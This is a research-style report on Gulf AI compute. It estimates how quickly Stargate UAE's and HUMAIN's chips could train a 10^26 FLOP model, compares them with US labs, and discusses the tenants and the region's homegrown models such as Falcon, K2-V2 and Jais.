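The number of processors in Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts has to be estimated from the power. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) describes 110,000 GB300 processors in Memphis whose servers alone use 220 megawatts, or 2 kilowatts per processor. With cooling and other overheads, the figure could approach 3 kilowatts. HUMAIN's 84-megawatt programme works out at 3.1 kilowatts per processor. So 200 megawatts would power between 67,000 and 100,000 processors, which would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 12 to 17 days.

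| Processors | What they represent | Days at 30% utilisation | Days at 40% | Days at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | HUMAIN's first planned supercomputer | 86 | 64 | 51 |
| 35,000 | One company's authorisation | 44 | 33 | 26 |
| 70,000 | The same, if "GB300" means a module with two processors | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| 67,000 | 200 MW at 3 kW each | 23 | 17 | 14 |
| 100,000 | 200 MW at 2 kW each | 15 | 12 | 9 |

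A team new to training at this scale might well start at 30 percent or below, since it would lose time to faulty chips and restarts. Training in 8-bit format would help because the processors run twice as fast in it, though preserving the model's quality takes skill. Neither adjustment changes the answer much, and every row of the table is under three months.

However, all 35,000 chips would have to be at one site. They need 70 to 105 megawatts, and HUMAIN has no confirmed site of that size in operation. If HUMAIN could use only the 11,000 chips in its Nvidia programme that are not meant for the American customer, the same run would take about 105 days.

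### Is 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP enough for a frontier model?

The best recent evidence on how much compute frontier models need came from Anthropic in early December 2026. Sam McCandlish, its chief architect, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each taken less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train (reported by the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). Anthropic later clarified that the figure includes the reinforcement learning after the main run (noted by BackslashN in *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026). By this standard, each company's authorisation would be enough for the final run of a frontier model, and so would Stargate's first phase.

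But Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the word "most" in the statement means Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The statement also covers only released models. Jiqizhixin reports that Anthropic has three unreleased models, and that the latest is markedly more capable than anything it sells. If the best models took five times as much compute, a training run on 35,000 processors would last about five and a half months. With Stargate's 200 megawatts, the run would take two to three months, which is still practical.

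A bigger problem is that McCandlish's figure describes what Anthropic needs, and a developer without Anthropic's methods and data would probably get a weaker model from the same 10<sup>26</sup> operations. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than that, and it is no longer considered a frontier model. So the Gulf allotments are big enough for a frontier training run if the developer already knows how to do one.

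### Against a leading developer's whole operation

The gap is much wider when the comparison covers all of a leading developer's compute. The company-wide totals in the table below are from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which calls them tentative.

| Compute | H100-equivalents | Days for 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| G42's or HUMAIN's authorisation, if fully installed | 87,500 | 33 |
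| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW (projected for December 2026) | 253,000 | 11 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana: Amazon, for Anthropic (November 2026) | 818,000 | 3.5 |
| Abilene, Texas: Oracle, for OpenAI (November 2026) | 1,019,000 | 2.8 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis: SpaceX, which now owns xAI (November 2026) | 1,112,000 | 2.6 |
| Anthropic, all sites (end of 2025) | over 1,000,000 | under 3 |
| OpenAI, all sites (end of 2025) | 1,700,000 | 1.7 |
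| Stargate UAE, full gigawatt (projected for January 2028) | 2,021,000 | 1.4 |

The last column only compares sizes, since a company would not normally devote all its sites, or even one whole site, to a single run. The estimates are also rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80 percent of its power estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, an error far too small to explain the nearly twentyfold gap between OpenAI and either Gulf company.

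In a year, 35,000 processors could complete about eleven training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each. The chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could complete more than 200. OpenAI trains fewer frontier models than that and uses the rest of its compute for experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users. Developers use experiments to find the better algorithms that make a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations sufficient. A Gulf company with 35,000 processors could train one strong model and still have most of its year's compute left, but it would have to choose its experiments far more carefully than OpenAI does, and serving users would leave it fewer chips for research.

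Each Gulf allotment is large by Chinese standards. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the biggest in China, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation. But Chinese developers can use many other sites. Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each about three-quarters as fast as an H100.

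The American totals are also growing quickly. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to roughly quadruple in 2026. That would give OpenAI almost 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. One Gulf authorisation equals just over 1 percent of that total, and Stargate's first phase about 4 percent. According to Epoch AI, the largest single data centre has doubled in size every seven months since August 2024, so even a site finished on time falls behind while its owners wait for the next licence or building.

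At its full gigawatt, Stargate UAE would have 2 million H100-equivalents, more compute than all of OpenAI had at the end of 2025. No Saudi project is close to that. But by 2028 Stargate UAE would be one large site among several. Epoch AI projects that OpenAI's site in Shackelford County, Texas, will reach 4.2 million H100-equivalents late that year. Epoch AI also lists OpenAI as the user of the Abu Dhabi chips, so the site may add more to OpenAI's total compute than to any Emirati developer's.

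## Who uses the chips, and what Gulf developers have trained

A data centre's owner can train its own models there only on capacity it has not rented out. In both countries, American companies are due to use most of the large blocks of capacity with a known user. Gulf developers have trained several respectable models, but the largest with published figures took only about a twentieth of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP this report uses as its benchmark for a frontier model.

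### OpenAI's place in Stargate UAE

Epoch AI calls G42 the "likely" owner of the chips that OpenAI is to use at Stargate UAE. Ownership is uncertain because the reported export terms would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 chips a year. The partners have not published their contract, so outsiders don't know how much capacity OpenAI must take, for how long or at what price. If Epoch AI is right that OpenAI is the only user, an American company would use all of the first 200 megawatts, even if G42 owns every chip.

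The split reported in May 2025, with one-fifth of the chips for G42 and four-fifths for American companies, is therefore a poor guide to who will train models, because it described who would receive the chips. If G42 installs its fifth at Stargate and rents it to OpenAI, Emirati developers would not get to use those chips.

The partners have not announced a plan to train any particular model in Abu Dhabi. The campus's stated purpose is to serve users, and its location suits that work better than training, because being near people in the Gulf and South Asia shortens response times but does not help a training run. Still, GB300s can do both, and OpenAI could switch some of them to training without telling anyone.

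Some of the users will be Emirati. In April 2026 the UAE government set a goal of using agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, in half of its sectors, services and operations within two years, according to EconoTimes. In November, Lee (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that OpenAI had signed agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and the public sector. The UAE would then make considerable use of Stargate through models that OpenAI trained and controls.

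### HUMAIN's tenants

HUMAIN's first supercomputer, with 18,000 GB300s, was meant for sovereign models, which a country controls itself. Six months after the May deals, HUMAIN (2025) announced that it would launch the cluster with xAI. HUMAIN said the infrastructure would support training future versions of xAI's Grok chatbots and serve as an "inference outpost", a place to run finished models. HUMAIN might keep part of the cluster, but the companies have not published how they will divide it.

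The cluster was meant to start a network of Saudi data centres built around xAI's 500-megawatt one. Musk said the first phase would be 50 megawatts, according to Argaam's *xAI, NVIDIA, HUMAIN to build 500-MW data center in Saudi Arabia* (2025). That is 2.8 kilowatts for each of the 18,000 chips, which is normal with cooling included, so the first phase is probably the first supercomputer. SceneNow reports that the deal also covered using Grok across Saudi Arabia and in HUMAIN ONE, HUMAIN's platform for AI agents.

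A year on, there is little public evidence of progress on the project. In November 2026, Hancock still described the 500-megawatt data centre as an announced plan that Nvidia chips "will" power. xAI already has a far larger cluster in Memphis, so it doesn't urgently need the Saudi site. The 50-megawatt phase is plausible, but the remaining 450 megawatts should count for little until construction starts or the US government licenses the chips.

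Amazon's project is the second-largest. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025) describes a plan by the two companies to install up to 150,000 AI processors in the "AI Zone" in Riyadh. HUMAIN's release describes them all as Nvidia GPUs, but Amazon's release also includes Amazon's Trainium chips. Amazon's version is more believable because Amazon will deploy and manage the hardware. The mix of chips makes the total computing power harder to estimate. At 500 processors per megawatt, the full 150,000 would need about 300 megawatts.

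The AI Zone is for both training and running models. Customers would reach leading models through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting access to them, and HUMAIN would resell Amazon's cloud services. Amazon and HUMAIN also agreed to work together on ALLaM, HUMAIN's Arabic model, but did not reserve a stated number of chips for it. *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026) reports that, by the end of August 2026, Amazon's Saudi cloud project was ready to launch within the year. That project may well be the ordinary cloud region that Amazon had already planned for the kingdom, and the report does not establish that any of the 150,000 processors have arrived.

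The October 2026 programme with Nvidia is smaller but gives the clearest division between tenant and host. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) lists 14 megawatts of Blackwell systems, with about 6,000 processors, and 70 megawatts of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems, with about 21,000. The unnamed American customer takes 50 of the 70 megawatts, and HUMAIN's cloud business takes the other 20. In processors, the customer's share is:

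21,000 × 50/70 = 15,000

15,000 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 56 percent

The American customer's share is 60 percent by power. It would be higher by computing speed, because the customer gets only the newer chips. HUMAIN would keep about 12,000 processors and rent some of them to its cloud customers. The American customer's systems are targeted for June 2027, a month or two before HUMAIN's own Vera Rubin systems, and both sets of systems depend on final agreements. The customer could be xAI, since 50 megawatts is also the size of Musk's first phase, but that phase was to use an older chip and nobody has confirmed a link.

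HUMAIN is also targeting 200 megawatts of Qualcomm systems for inference, according to Covington (2025). Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* reports that the cloud company Nebius has a preliminary agreement for up to half of the first 100 megawatts at HUMAIN's planned project in Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea. Nebius is based in Amsterdam and rents computing power to AI developers, so the final users could be anywhere.

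| HUMAIN project | Planned capacity | Known users | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 500 MW, starting with 50 MW | xAI | Training Grok and running it |
| Amazon's AI Zone | About 300 MW (estimated from 150,000 processors) | Customers of Amazon and HUMAIN | Training and inference |
| Qualcomm systems | 200 MW | HUMAIN's customers | Inference |
| Oxagon, first phase | 100 MW | Nebius, up to 50 MW | Not stated |
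| Nvidia programme of October 2026 | 84 MW | Unnamed US customer, 50 MW | Not stated |

These projects total about 1,180 megawatts if none of them overlap. xAI and the unnamed customer would use 550 megawatts, or 47 percent, and Amazon would manage another quarter. Without xAI's project, the only capacity set aside for a tenant known to be American is the unnamed customer's 50 megawatts, out of about 680, although Amazon's zone could attract many more American tenants. The table leaves out the AMD systems already running because HUMAIN has not published a breakdown of who uses them.

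### The homegrown models

Gulf developers were training large models well before the 2025 deals. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023. According to the institute's technical report, *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023), the model has 180 billion parameters and learned from 3.5 trillion tokens. With the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token:

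6 × (1.8 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

This was one of the largest training runs that any developer had openly documented. The institute used up to 4,096 A100s rented from Amazon's cloud, which have about as much computing power as 1,400 H100s. G42's 2025 authorisation covers more than 60 times that much computing power.

The institute then moved to smaller models trained on more text. The largest Falcon-H1 model, released in May 2025, has 34 billion parameters and took almost exactly as much compute to train as Falcon 180B. The largest Gulf training run with published figures is probably the one for K2-V2, which the Mohamed bin Zayed University of AI in Abu Dhabi released in December 2025.

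| Model trained from scratch | Parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | Share of 10<sup>26</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 180B (2023) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.8% |
| Falcon-H1 34B (2025) | 34 billion | Up to 18 trillion | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 3.7% |
| K2-V2 (2025) | 70 billion | 12 trillion | 5.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 5.0% |
| ALLaM 7B, from-scratch version | 7 billion | 5.2 trillion | 2.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.2% |

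The estimates leave out reinforcement learning and failed experiments, but those would have to use an enormous amount of compute to close a twentyfold gap. Gulf developers' training compute also grew slowly between 2023 and 2025. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's best model of 2023, at about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, five times as much as Falcon 180B. K2-V2 used only about a third more compute than Falcon 180B, while frontier training compute grew severalfold.

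The same university and companies in the G42 group developed Jais, a family of Arabic and English models, in a similar way. They trained the first version in 2023 on Condor Galaxy 1, a supercomputer in California that the American chip company Cerebras built with G42. Jais 2, from December 2025, has 70 billion parameters and was also trained from scratch. To reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, developers would have to train a model of that size on about 240 trillion tokens, twenty times as many as were used for K2-V2.

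Other Gulf models start from foreign ones, which saves most of the cost of training. The university and G42 made K2 Think, a reasoning model released in September 2025, by further training Qwen2.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The university based the second version on its own K2-V2 instead, so all of its training is now Emirati.

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, which developed ALLaM before HUMAIN took it over, built several versions on Meta's Llama 2 and trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch. A later 34-billion-parameter version powers HUMAIN Chat, the company's Arabic chatbot. In November 2025 HUMAIN said it would use Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open models, to train HUMAIN Chat. That could mean starting from a Nemotron model, which would make the result hard to call homegrown, or only using one to produce training data.

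The best independent comparison of quality is from December 2025, when Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave K2-V2 a score of 46 on its Intelligence Index. The leading model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, had 73. K2-V2's score was good for a model whose developers published its training data and code, but it was well behind the frontier, which has since advanced a long way. Good Arabic, the main reason to use Jais or ALLaM, counts for little in the index.

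### Would more chips produce a frontier model?

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang argued in HUMAIN's November 2025 release that AI is infrastructure like electricity, and that "every industry will use it, and every country will build it". Nvidia profits if governments believe this. HUMAIN has adopted the ambition, at least for data centres. Fortune (2025) reports that it wants to supply 6 percent of the world's AI computing power by 2034, which would put it behind only the United States and China. Reuters' prediction of a "third power centre" also rests on the idea that a country with enough chips becomes an AI power.

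The training record is awkward for this view, because a shortage of chips explains only part of the gap. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model of December 2024, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 took fewer operations to train than Falcon 180B and about two-thirds as many as K2-V2 did a year later, yet it came close to the best American models of its time. DeepSeek got a stronger model than the Gulf developers with fewer operations because it had better methods, including a design that uses only a small part of the model for each token.

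Chips do help a laboratory find better methods, though. A cluster of 35,000 Blackwell chips could repeat K2-V2's main training run in about 40 hours, or some twenty times in just over a month. Researchers in Abu Dhabi could use it to test far more ideas than they have been able to so far. xAI is an encouraging precedent, since Musk founded it in 2023 and it had a frontier model by early 2025. But Musk hired experienced researchers from Google and OpenAI and gave them one of the world's largest clusters to themselves. Neither G42 nor HUMAIN has publicly set aside a cluster of 35,000 chips for its own models, or announced a training run near 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

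HUMAIN's collaboration with the French developer Mistral, which both companies value in the hundreds of millions of euros, is the closest thing to a plan for training frontier models. The companies intend to develop frontier models that are strong in Arabic, and models for cybersecurity and voice, according to Mistral (2026). They have not announced a model size or a date for a training run, and Mistral has only agreed to "explore" using HUMAIN's data centres. The deal would bring in experienced researchers, which buying chips does not. It could also produce a French model with Saudi funding, depending on who directs the training and who owns the result.

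### The case for being a host

Lutnick's description of the Emirati campus as an American outpost fits Stargate UAE much better than Huang's vision does. G42 doesn't seem to mind. EconoTimes reports that its chief executive, Peng Xiao, wants the UAE to export AI services and has said the planned infrastructure could reach about four billion people. That figure is roughly the population within 3,200 kilometres, not a forecast of customers, and G42 has named no overseas buyers. An exporter of AI services needs data centres, fast connections and good models, but it can rent the models rather than train its own.

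Xiao has also called frontier open models "essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Anyone can download and run an open model, so G42 could offer a foreign one on its own chips without depending on OpenAI. This would give the UAE more independence than renting a closed model and would cost far less than training its own. G42 would still rely on other developers to keep releasing good open models.

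Hosting could also give the Gulf states influence over American companies, though they have little at present. Stargate's first phase is such a small part of OpenAI's compute that OpenAI could do without it. The full gigawatt would be harder to replace, but even then Washington could cut off new chips faster than Abu Dhabi could profit from a dispute with its tenants. Investment may give the Gulf states more influence than hosting. Lee reports that Gulf funds were discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, and a large shareholder can influence a company without shutting off its compute.

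Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told Hancock that the G42 and HUMAIN chip deals should survive Huang's departure from Nvidia because they rest on agreements between governments, though they lose their main driver. Winter-Levy pointed out in the same article that Huang had been the public face of Nvidia's case for sovereign AI and had his own relationships with Gulf leaders. Hosting can continue without such an advocate because the tenants want the capacity anyway. A homegrown frontier programme depends more on someone persuading Gulf rulers to pay for it and American officials to allow it.

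Hosting chips builds fewer local skills than it might seem. Amazon has promised to train 100,000 Saudis in cloud computing and generative AI, which should help Saudi companies use AI but won't teach many people to design a frontier model. The most relevant experience comes from running a large cluster, where engineers learn to deal with faulty chips and interrupted training. OpenAI and Oracle will run the cluster at Stargate UAE, and Amazon will run the one in the AI Zone. Local engineers can learn more from running HUMAIN's own cloud, even though it is much smaller.

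HUMAIN also has financial reasons to favour hosting. *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) reports that the company is looking for outside investors while the Saudi government restrains its spending. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reports that it is also preparing for a possible stock market listing but has set no date. A tenant such as the unnamed American customer brings in rent that lenders and shareholders can count on. Training a frontier model would take up the same chips for months, and the model might turn out worse than ones anyone can download for free and would need a successor within a year. HUMAIN's owners could still pay for one, for prestige or security, but they would have to turn away paying customers.
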